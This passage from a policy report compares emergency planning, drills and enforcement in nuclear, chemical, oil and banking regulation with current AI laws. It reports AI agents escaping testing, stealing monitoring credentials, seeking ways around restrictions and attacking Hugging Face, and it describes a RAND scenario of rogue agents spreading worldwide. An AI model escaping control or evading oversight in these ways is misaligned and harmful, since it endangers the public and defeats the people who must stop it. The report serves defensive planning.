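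Authorities can correct some findings without repeating the exercise. At a 2024 drill for the Cooper nuclear station in Nebraska, FEMA made a Level 1 finding about the calibration of monitoring instruments that Missouri's emergency agency was responsible for. The agency presented the instruments on 17 June, and FEMA checked that all of them were calibrated and closed the finding without another exercise, according to a letter in the NRC's records. That seems right, because an inspector can verify that an instrument is calibrated by looking at it, whereas county staff can only show that they write correct warnings by writing one.

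Under an inspection procedure that the NRC issued in July 2026, inspectors also watch the operator's own critique after the exercise and review how it dealt with weaknesses from earlier drills. A crew that makes a mistake and catches it in the critique is better prepared than one that thinks everything went well. FEMA also presents its preliminary findings at a public meeting. It planned to hold one in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, on 1 May 2026, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *FEMA to Evaluate Readiness of the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania*.

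### Fantasy documents

An operator can submit a complete, well-organised plan that nobody could carry out. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents". They reassure the public that experts have a danger under control when nobody knows how to control it. His main cases are plans for surviving a nuclear war, cleaning up a huge oil spill in Alaska and evacuating Long Island after an accident at the Shoreham nuclear plant. BP's later oil spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico fits the description well.

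Clarke argues that fantasy documents are most likely where planners have little real experience. They then rely on experience of something that looks similar, as when civil defence officials compared evacuating cities before a nuclear attack with evacuating them before a hurricane. An organization may sincerely come to believe its own plan and accept a risk that it would otherwise have refused.

Clarke's argument poses a problem for anyone who wants contingency plans for AI, because developers have had few accidents to learn from. Modelling a worst case for AI agents on a leaking chlorine tank is the kind of borrowing that Clarke distrusts.

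Defenders of planning reply that the work of planning is worth more than the document. President Eisenhower said in 1957 that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything". The disaster researcher E. L. Quarantelli similarly described preparedness as a continuing process. On this view, people who have planned together know one another's jobs and phone numbers, and can improvise when an accident doesn't match the plan.

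The 1989 crash of United Airlines Flight 232 in Sioux City, Iowa, is often given as an example of the value of exercises. Local emergency services had rehearsed an airliner crash two years earlier, and 184 of the 296 people aboard survived. The response also benefited from luck, because the hospitals were changing shifts and had two sets of staff available, and members of the Air National Guard happened to be on duty at the airport. It is therefore hard to tell how many survivors the rehearsal saved.

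The argument that planning builds working relationships is persuasive only where the people who will respond have done the planning. The four oil companies that filed near-copies of BP's plan can't have built many such relationships by writing them. A demanding exercise is probably the best way to tell whether Clarke's criticism applies to a particular plan, provided the participants don't agree beforehand to remove the difficult parts.

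### Do exercises improve real responses?

Many legal rules require exercises, but the research supporting them is relatively weak, and much of it comes from health care. *Effectiveness of Hospital Staff Mass-Casualty Incident Training Methods* (Hsu et al., 2004) reviewed 21 studies, 17 of them on disaster drills. It concluded that drills helped staff become familiar with procedures and revealed weaknesses in a hospital's response, but most of the studies had serious design flaws. Many studies in this field measure participants' confidence before and after an exercise, which is weak evidence of how they would perform months later.

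Skryabina and colleagues (2020) came closer to a real test of exercises by surveying and interviewing health workers who had responded to the 2017 bombing at the Manchester Arena in England. Staff who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared. But more capable or interested staff may be more likely to join exercises, and feeling prepared does not show that more patients survived.

A better study would randomly assign some hospitals or counties to hold exercises and compare how they handled later emergencies with how the rest did. But serious emergencies are so rare that researchers might wait decades for enough of them. The lack of strong evidence is therefore only a weak reason to doubt exercises, though it does mean that regulators can't claim to know whether two or three years is the right interval between them.

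EPA justifies its 2026 proposal partly by the lack of specific data showing that current standards reduce the number of accidental releases. The number of releases is the wrong measure for exercises, because they prepare people for what happens after a release and might not reduce that number even when they are very effective.

Exercises also do little good if nobody acts on the results. In July 2004, Louisiana officials rehearsed their response to "Hurricane Pam", a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans and trapped many residents who had no transport. They had not finished the resulting plans when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. EPA's current rule addresses this by requiring an evaluation report within 90 days of a tabletop or field exercise, with a schedule for carrying out the report's recommendations.

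### Governments rehearse an AI crisis

The best-documented AI exercises are RAND's "Day After AGI" series. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at every intellectual task. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour session. RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

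*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise on rogue AI agents that was run four times, beginning in spring 2025, and in which attribution proved very important. In the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread worldwide and are taking over factories.

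The players wanted to deter China militarily if they blamed it for the attack, but wanted its help to lock down networks if they thought AI agents were acting alone. They saw little chance of doing both. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but they didn't know which ones those were or whether the government could shut them down. They asked for a shutdown plan written before a crisis, backup systems, and ways to work quickly with the companies involved. One group realised that its response relied on communication networks that the agents had probably compromised.

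These findings are a useful list of missing preparations, but the exercise did not test any plan. Players discussed options for two hours without operating any systems. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND lists no participants from AI companies, so no player could be expected to know how a developer would stop its agents.

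*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with a less extreme crisis and more senior participants. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials per session played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-funded developer, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

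The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also depended on what the developer chose to share and had no independent way to check it. Both problems would have been familiar to Australian officials in September 2026. The officials also found specific, practical advice for the most exposed organizations more useful than a broad public warning.

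Time pressure also changed the players' advice. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. This is a reason to settle emergency procedures before such pressure arises.

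### A drill for an AI developer

Tabletop exercises like RAND's should come first, because they are cheap and show who expects to make the decisions. A developer also needs to measure how long a shutdown takes. The illustrative drill below combines the Coast Guard's unannounced exercises with problems OpenAI had in July, and its figures are invented.

The developer chooses a service that nobody urgently needs, such as a model that summarises meetings for 40 business customers. The customers have agreed in their contracts to one unannounced interruption a year. Some copies of the model run on the developer's own machines and others at a cloud company. Independent evaluators prepare three difficulties:

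1. They start one extra copy that is missing from the developer's records, since OpenAI found its last version only after the main shutdown.
2. They block the responders' usual chat and monitoring tools, because the agents in July obtained credentials for a monitoring tool.
3. They raise the alarm at 02:10 on a Sunday.

A responder answers by phone at 02:18 and orders the shutdown at 02:31. The developer's own copies stop at 02:40. The cloud company first has to call back to check that the order is genuine, so its copies run until 03:25. Staff find the extra copy at 05:10.

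An evaluator should record the shutdown time as three hours, because a dangerous system would have kept running that long. The developer could truthfully report 30 minutes, but only for stopping its own copies.

The evaluators also contact all 40 customers, because the developer can see that their requests have stopped but not whether their work continues. Suppose 33 switched to a fallback within 15 minutes and five more did so after a phone call. The other two could not switch because their fallback was another company's product built on the same model, a fact their contracts did not reveal.

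An evaluator must be able to cancel the drill at once if a real emergency begins. The drill is seriously limited because the meeting software does not resist shutdown, whereas OpenAI's agents actively looked for ways around their restrictions. Security testers could occasionally simulate such an agent by using stolen credentials to interfere with the shutdown. Some proposals would require developers to demonstrate shutdown to a regulator, and timed drills like this one could provide the evidence.

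### When to revise the plan

A developer's plan can become outdated between exercises. At least four events should trigger a revision, though this list is also inferred from industrial practice.

A new model or new permissions can allow more harm than the plan's worst case assumes. A new hosting site adds machines to the shutdown list and brings in another company that must be able to recognise a genuine shutdown order. The developer should revise the plan before any of these changes takes effect.

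The fourth event is a near miss, after which the developer should revise the plan before resuming the work. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July. If it had first needed to write down how its plan would handle another takeover of an internal service, someone might have asked why an agent had taken over the service the first time.

Yearly review is much too slow to keep a plan current as developers release new models. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August, Sonnet 4.5 in September, Haiku 4.5 in October and Opus 4.5 in November. A plan reviewed only in January would have been out of date for most of that year.

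If staff had to rewrite the whole plan for every release, producing a long document every two months, they would soon start copying the last one. A short update would be enough for most releases, covering where the model runs, what it can reach, who can stop it and how fast it might cause harm. An EPA rule suggests when to do more. It requires chemical sites to redo their hazard analysis when a change could double or halve the distance at which a chemical release would cause harm. Similarly, if tests show that a new model could complete an attack in half the time, the developer should repeat the shutdown drill before customers come to depend on the model.

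## Approval, inspection and penalties

An operator that has never had a serious accident can easily put off drills and updates to its emergency plan. Regulators enforce planning duties in four main ways, which differ in whether an official must approve the plan and in what the operator loses if the plan is poor.

### Approval before operation

A new American nuclear plant cannot get its operating licence until the NRC finds "reasonable assurance" that people would be protected in a radiological emergency. The NRC itself assesses the operator's plan and relies on FEMA's review of the state and local plans.

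Once the plant has its licence, the operator can change its emergency plan without prior approval only if the change does not weaken the plan. According to the eCFR, an operator that wants fewer emergency staff on the night shift, for example, must first analyse whether the change would reduce its ability to respond. If it would not, the operator can make the change and report it to the NRC within 30 days. Otherwise, it must apply to amend its licence and wait for approval. People with no direct responsibility for the emergency programme must also review it, normally every year and at least every two years.

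If the NRC later finds that the plant's preparedness no longer gives reasonable assurance, the operator has four months to correct the deficiencies. If it doesn't, the commissioners decide whether to shut the plant down or take other action. The operator can argue that the deficiencies don't matter much at its plant, that temporary measures cover them, or that there are other compelling reasons to keep running. The NRC can also act before the four months are up.

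The NRC has copied the four-month rule into Part 53, its new set of rules for commercial nuclear plants. The details may still change in the overhaul the NRC proposed in July 2026 (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

Four months would be a long time for an AI developer to operate with a deficient plan. The 2025 Anthropic releases listed earlier were all less than four months apart. A similar rule for AI developers would need a shorter period, or a freeze on new models until the developer had corrected the plan.

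### Approval with spot checks

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement must also approve an offshore oil operator's plan. The operator may work for up to two years during the review if it certifies in writing that it can respond to a worst-case spill. The bureau can then inspect the equipment and order exercises without warning.

Regulators approved BP's oil spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico even though it listed walruses, which don't live there, among the local wildlife. Approval achieves little if nobody reads the plan critically, and it can even help the operator, who can point to the regulator's signature. A surprise exercise is harder to pass with a copied plan because it tests whether the response boats actually arrive.

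### Filing and inspection

An American chemical operator sends its risk management plan to the EPA and can run the site without waiting for approval. The agency audits some plans, choosing them at random or by criteria such as an accident at the site or the amount of a substance held there. It can then require changes and seek fines.

This is cheap enough to cover thousands of sites, but a bad plan may go unexamined for years. European authorities inspect more often. Under the Seveso directive, they must visit upper-tier sites at least once a year unless they have drawn up an inspection programme based on each site's hazards. Operators do not need prior approval of their internal emergency plans, but the authorities must prohibit operation if the measures for preventing or limiting a major accident are seriously deficient.

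### Five banks that failed the review

The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation repeatedly review American banks' resolution plans and impose heavier sanctions the longer a bank leaves a deficiency uncorrected. The sanctions begin only if both agencies reject a plan.

On 13 April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly found that the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo were "not credible" or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy. The banks had until 1 October to correct the deficiencies, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016). Only the FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and only the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's, so those two banks had until July 2017 instead. Requiring both agencies to agree protects banks from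 one regulator's mistake, but here it also gave two banks more time to address weaknesses that one agency already considered disqualifying.

Four of the five banks corrected their plans in time. Wells Fargo corrected its governance but left deficiencies in two other areas. The first was "legal entity rationalization", which means simplifying a company's structure so its parts can be separated in a failure. The second was "shared services", the systems and staff that several subsidiaries depend on and would still need if one of them failed.

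On 13 December the agencies barred Wells Fargo from establishing international bank entities and from acquiring any non-bank subsidiary. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016), the agencies would also cap the bank's non-bank and broker-dealer assets at their level of 30 September 2016 if its revised plan of March 2017 was still inadequate. If the deficiencies lasted two years, the agencies could require the bank to sell parts of its business.

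Wells Fargo submitted a better plan in March. The agencies accepted it on 24 April 2017 and lifted the limits (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies*, 2017). The limits had lasted 132 days.

The sanctions on Wells Fargo were well designed because they restricted the bank's growth without cutting off its existing customers, so the agencies could impose them without risking the kind of crisis the plan was meant to prevent. The bank also knew what would happen if it delayed further. But the agencies only obtained a better plan, and nobody had to decide whether to use it.

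### The plan that Switzerland did not use

Swiss authorities had to make that decision in March 2023, when customers were rapidly withdrawing money from Credit Suisse, one of the country's two global banks. The financial regulator, FINMA, had prepared a resolution that would have wiped out the shareholders, converted bonds into new capital and kept the bank running while it restructured.

On Sunday 19 March, the government announced instead that UBS, the country's other global bank, would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs, with state guarantees and central bank loans. Finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter argued that following the prepared plan would have risked an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, later concluded that the authorities could have carried out a resolution instead.

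If the board is right, Switzerland had a workable plan but its leaders were unwilling to use it. Their caution is understandable, because no country had ever put a bank of this global importance through such a resolution, and markets were already nervous after bank failures in the United States that month. The preparation may also have helped the authorities negotiate, since they could fall back on the plan if UBS refused. But if UBS fails, Switzerland no longer has a second global bank that could buy it.

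An official who could order the shutdown of a widely used AI model might hesitate for similar reasons. The shutdown would visibly harm hospitals and banks within hours, while the harm it prevented would remain uncertain. Tested fallbacks would help, and in the worst cases so would a trigger agreed beforehand, because it could start the shutdown without waiting for an official to decide. This is an inference from the Swiss case, and a bank run differs in many ways from a loss of control over an AI system.

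### Holding developers to their own words

California, New York and Illinois do not require frontier developers to have an approved emergency plan to operate. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer writes its own safety framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the company does not follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices, because they hold much of the expertise, while government bodies verify their claims.

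Holding developers to their own published frameworks lets a state start enforcing before its officials know what a good AI emergency plan looks like, but it also gives developers a reason to make vague promises. If one developer promises to pause a suspicious agent within 30 minutes, another promises to act "promptly", and both take 50 minutes, the first has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't. A developer can also weaken its promise as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, whereas a nuclear operator needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it weakens its plan. California could reduce the problem by requiring every framework to include a few measurable commitments, such as the longest acceptable time to stop a model.

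The European Commission has stronger powers, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026 to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. These powers are closer to the threat that a nuclear or chemical operator faces, although they largely don't cover models used only for research before release.

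### Who checks the developer?

Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, according to the National Law Review. From 1 January 2028, large developers must have an outside auditor check whether they comply with their own frameworks. They must publish a redacted summary and give the full report to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would also require independent audits and replace differing state rules with a single national standard.

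A compliance audit only checks whether the company did what it promised, even if the promise would be useless in an emergency. The nuclear rules go further by requiring independent reviewers to evaluate the plant's drills and capabilities as well as its procedures. An AI auditor could similarly watch a timed shutdown, count the copies still running and compare the result with the framework.

California has focused on auditors. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813 concerns standards for organizations that independently verify AI systems. CalMatters reports that Governor Newsom has accelerated both laws. In November 2026, a panel he had convened recommended going further by requiring independent testing of models and licensing auditors, who could lose their state licences if they lacked sufficient independence or expertise.

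The panel also suggested that state officials consider assigning auditors to developers, so that developers no longer choose who evaluates them. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. His colleagues had admitted much the same after investigating the Hugging Face attack. Under state assignment, a developer could not switch to a friendlier auditor the next year. However, the number of people able to evaluate frontier models would not increase, and auditors would still need the company's cooperation to understand its systems.

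### Plans written for the auditor

Publication and audits can make plans worse. A company that expects journalists, rivals and prosecutors to read its plan has reason to leave out weaknesses and avoid deadlines it might miss. Kierans and colleagues cite research showing that Japan's system of nuclear governance before Fukushima encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance. They recommend that developers document how they dealt with difficult safety problems and explain their trade-offs, because a completed checklist may hide both.

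A company can deceive itself even in a confidential plan, and outside readers sometimes catch what officials miss, so keeping the whole plan secret is not a solution. Bank regulators compromise by requiring resolution plans to have a public part and a confidential part. In its April 2016 letter to Wells Fargo, the Federal Reserve (2016) also required a separate public section on how the bank had addressed its deficiencies. The public could see that the regulators had rejected the plan and what the bank claimed to have done about it. An AI developer could likewise publish its commitments and drill results while sharing its list of weak points only with the regulator.

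The regulator should also treat an admitted weakness more leniently than a hidden one. A developer might report that its last shutdown drill took three hours when its framework allowed one. If the regulator immediately imposes the maximum fine, the developer will probably make its next drill easier. The four-month period in nuclear law and the banks' October deadline both give operators time to correct a deficiency before heavier sanctions begin.

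### Fines and company size

The table compares the maximum penalties with the revenue of two invented companies. The penalty under the AI Kill Switch Act, which is still a bill, is based on a ten-day violation.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million in annual revenue | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.2% to 0.6% | 0.005% to 0.015% |
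| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 3% | 3% |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $2 million a day | 4% | 0.1% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an order | $20 million a day | 40% | 1% |

The state maximum fines are small even for the smallest company they cover. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, or $1 million in less than half an hour. Delaying a release by one day to finish a drill could cost it far more than the fine for skipping the drill. However, fines for several violations could add up, and a developer publicly found to have broken its safety promises might lose customers.

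The European penalty is based on a percentage of turnover, so it grows with the company and comes to $600 million for the larger developer. The fixed minimum of €15 million applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, including well-funded laboratories with almost no sales.

A daily penalty gives an operator a reason to correct a violation quickly. The Kill Switch Act's penalty of $2 million a day exceeds the smaller company's entire daily revenue of about $1.4 million. For the larger one, even $20 million a day may be too little. If obeying a shutdown order would cost it $30 million a day in lost sales, defying the order would be cheaper, at least until a court intervened. Enforcing the order would require something other than a fine, such as the power to have cloud companies cut off the model's computing.

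### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. It was the first suit by a state over these cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on older, more general laws, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance.

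In its unfair competition claim, the state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models. In its nuisance claim, the state alleges that unsafe testing endangered businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this potential harm outweighed the testing's social value. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used an exploitable environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

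OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That description is awkward because its staff had already received warnings from the discoveries of May and June. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a company spokesperson replies that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and cites the company's published investigations and stronger safeguards. The fact that other developers have the same problem is a weak defence of how OpenAI handled the warnings, but it is a reasonable argument for industry-wide rules.

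The state wants court orders to make OpenAI's testing safer, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the complaint's claim that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 cases as one violation each for the two named defendants, the penalties would be:

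80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement that reached a consumer. Court orders matter more for emergency planning than the money does, because a judge could require monitoring, isolation and a tested shutdown, in effect writing part of a contingency plan after the accident. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The suit could also affect what other developers are willing to admit. The 80 cases came from OpenAI itself, and Bonta has used the number in his public statements. A company that keeps poor records would have had fewer to report. The state is right to use evidence of real danger, but a future planning law could bar penalties based solely on prompt, complete reports of near misses.

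### Negligence and the cost of an accident

Someone harmed by an AI system can also sue for negligence, even if no law requires emergency planning. The tugboat ruling of 1932 suggests that a developer could not excuse a missing shutdown control merely by showing that its rivals lack one too. Kierans and colleagues add that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can help a court decide what was reasonable.

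The same paper notes that a nuclear operator remains liable for harm caused by third parties if its security was inadequate. It argues that AI companies should likewise remain clearly responsible when others misuse their systems. This would give developers a stronger reason to prepare for the theft of model weights. But a victim might struggle to prove which model caused the harm, and an accident could cost more than the developer owns.

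Nuclear law partly addresses that last problem by requiring operators to insure the clean-up of their sites. Each reactor site must have $1.06 billion of cover, or the most that private insurers generally offer if that is less. If stabilising and decontaminating the site would cost more than $100 million, the insurance money must pay first for making the reactor safe and then for decontamination. The operator reports its cover to the NRC every year. Separate rules under the Price-Anderson Act deal with compensation for the public.

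After an AI accident, a developer close to bankruptcy might stop paying the responders and cloud companies it needs to find the remaining copies of a model. Insurance or a reserved fund could help by paying for containment first, then for restoring the victims' systems. The California, New York and Illinois laws require neither.

Insurers would have trouble pricing AI cover, because they have few AI accidents to learn from and one faulty model could harm thousands of policyholders at once. The nuclear rule accepts whatever cover is available when insurers offer little, but for AI that might be very little at first. A regulator could then ask for a cash reserve large enough to run the developer's own shutdown plan for a fixed period, say 30 days. Timed drills would help the regulator estimate the cost.

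## What AI law requires today

No AI law in force in late 2026 requires a developer to write an emergency plan, keep the means to carry it out and rehearse it with public authorities, though several laws require parts of this. California makes the largest developers describe how they respond to serious incidents, which they can do in a paragraph. The EU AI Act will require developers of certain systems to build a working way to stop those systems.

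### California's seven words

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Its main provision, reproduced by the legal research service Counsel Stack, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. The eighth is "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", but the list gives no further detail on incident response.

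A developer could probably comply by writing that a trained team investigates every incident and takes appropriate action, without naming anyone with the authority to stop a model. The act defines a framework as "technical and organizational protocols", which suggests more than a statement of intent, but it doesn't specify what a response protocol must contain.

The definition of "critical safety incident" narrows the duty further, because the theft of model weights or a loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer could therefore write a response section that applies mostly after somebody has been hurt. The section need not cover stolen weights that have not yet been used or, arguably, agents that have broken into another company without injuring anyone, even though a response could do the most good at those stages.

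The tenth subject partly covers this. The developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Managing that risk could well include stopping a test. But the act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company can easily persuade itself that a routine hacking test carries no such risk.

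Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. No other provision in SB 53 regularly gives emergency officials information about unreleased models before an accident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from this kind of internal work. Still, a risk assessment need not include where a model runs or who can stop it, and the act doesn't require the office to write its own response plan.

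The published framework may also be less informative than the developer's own version, because the developer can redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer has to keep the unredacted text for five years, but the act does not require it to send that text to the state, so officials might have only the public version in an emergency.

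### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, also requires developers to write a framework covering how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, as Morrison Foerster notes. According to Kodama and Chen, this framework will have to be more detailed than the one required in California.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains a section on rulemaking authority. The office in charge is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already requires banks and insurers to keep written plans for cyberattacks and business continuity and to test them at least once a year. If its authority extends to the content of AI frameworks, the department could model AI rules on these requirements.

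The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's seven words. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes them as "incident response protocols", which slightly overstates them. Developers in Illinois must report incidents from 1 January 2027 but do not need a framework until 1 January 2028, although most will already have one for California. The emergency agency will receive a redacted copy of each yearly audit report.

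From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement. The statement must include designated regulatory contacts, according to the National Law Review. This is a weaker condition than the one for nuclear operators, who need an adequate emergency plan to get a licence. The statement tells officials whom to call, but a regulatory contact may be a lawyer who is available only during office hours.

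All three states let a developer meet certain duties by following an equivalent federal rule, once one exists, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits, but the rule need not require any report to Illinois. This would spare companies from filing twice, though the state's emergency agency might then learn of an incident only if the federal government told it.

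Congress has not yet enacted such a rule. *United States*, Tam's guide for developers and the businesses that use their models, reports that the federal government has largely favoured voluntary safeguards. Bipartisan bills would require incident reports and ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November 2026.

### Europe's largest models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the models and their hardware against attack. Providers must also report "serious incidents and possible corrective measures to address them", but the article doesn't require them to prepare any measures in advance.

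The voluntary Code of Practice contains more detail. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that have signed its safety and security chapter. A company that declines to sign, such as Meta, must show by other adequate means that it complies with the act, and may receive more requests for information and model access.

Several of the Code's commitments would belong in an emergency plan. Signatories promise to proceed with a model only while its systemic risks are acceptable, and otherwise to restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary. They assign responsibility for managing serious incidents to senior executives. Their security measures include a team to handle breaches and help the company recover. They must also treat a model that might copy itself out of the company as an insider threat, as they would a disloyal employee. This is a sensible way to make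 security departments consider loss of control.

The Code also keeps officials better informed after the first message than the American laws do. A company must send an updated report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report analyzing the root cause within 60 days of the resolution. Because these later reports can fill in the details, a company has less reason to hold back its first message until it understands everything, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case.

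Together, these commitments come closer to a contingency plan than anything in the three state laws. But the Code sets no time limit for stopping a model and requires no drill with public authorities. A signatory can also promise to withdraw a model without having measured how long that takes.

### High-risk systems in Europe

The AI Act's high-risk rules concern particular uses of AI, such as ranking emergency calls by urgency. Suppose dispatchers at a city's call centre notice that their system is placing suspected heart attacks near the bottom of the queue.

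Article 14 requires the developer to supply the system with a way, such as a button, for the people overseeing it to stop it and make it "come to a halt in a safe state". Article 9 requires the developer to check before sale that the system meets requirements of this kind, so the developer should have tested the stop function at least once.

Article 26 requires the call centre, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the call centre has reason to think the system endangers people's health or safety even when staff use it as instructed, it must "suspend the use of that system". It must also inform the developer or distributor, and the authorities, without undue delay. The dispatchers have a clearer instruction than OpenAI's on-call staff had on 27 June, because a reason for concern is enough to require suspension before anyone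 has established the cause.

The developer then has its own duty under Article 20. If it has reason to think the system breaks the act's rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the deployers. To inform them, it will in practice need an up-to-date list of who uses the system, although the article doesn't mention one.

While the system is off, the dispatchers have to rank incoming calls by hand. None of these four articles requires them to have practised. Article 15 comes closest, because it allows developers to make a system robust through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", but the word "may" makes the backup optional. The AI Act therefore requires the call centre to switch off its system without requiring it to prepare for the shutdown. The continuity duties in NIS2, Europe's cybersecurity law, might require that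 preparation if they apply to the centre.

The call centre would not yet have these duties in late 2026. Legislators that year postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems classed by their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. They did so partly because the technical standards for compliance were late.

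### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to systems whose training used more computing power than a threshold set by decree. Operators of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and must set up a risk management system that monitors AI safety incidents and responds to them. They must also report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

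This is a firmer duty than California's, because the operator has to set up a working arrangement as well as describe one. But the article leaves the details to the ministry and mentions no drills, time limits or cooperation with emergency services. The government has also said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

### The seven parts, compared

The table compares these laws with the seven parts of an industrial planning duty. China is missing because its guide on AI incidents is only recommended practice.

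| Part of the duty | California, New York and Illinois | EU: largest models | EU: high-risk systems | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers, by computing power and revenue | Models, mainly by computing power | Systems, by use; covers developers and deployers | Systems, by computing power |
| Planning basis | Partial: types of catastrophe, with no speed | Partial: signatories write their own risk scenarios | Partial: foreseeable risks of each system | Partial: risks over the system's life |
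| Emergency levels and notification | Notification only | Notification only | Notification only | Monitoring only |
| Means of response | A description of the developer's approach | Partial: executives in charge and a security team | A way to stop the system; backup optional | A system for responding, with no set contents |
| Joint planning with authorities | None; officials receive risk summaries | None | None | None |
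| Exercises and revision | Yearly review; no exercises | Regular review; no exercises | Test before sale; no exercises | None |
| Enforcement | Fines | Fines; restriction or withdrawal of the model | Fines; restriction or withdrawal of the system | Corrective orders, then small fines |

Most of the empty cells arise because the laws are modelled on early industry frameworks, which developers wrote largely to decide whether a model was safe enough to release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine frameworks, including six American state bills, the European code and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. These laws therefore cover the assessment of a model in more detail than how staff should respond when it misbehaves.

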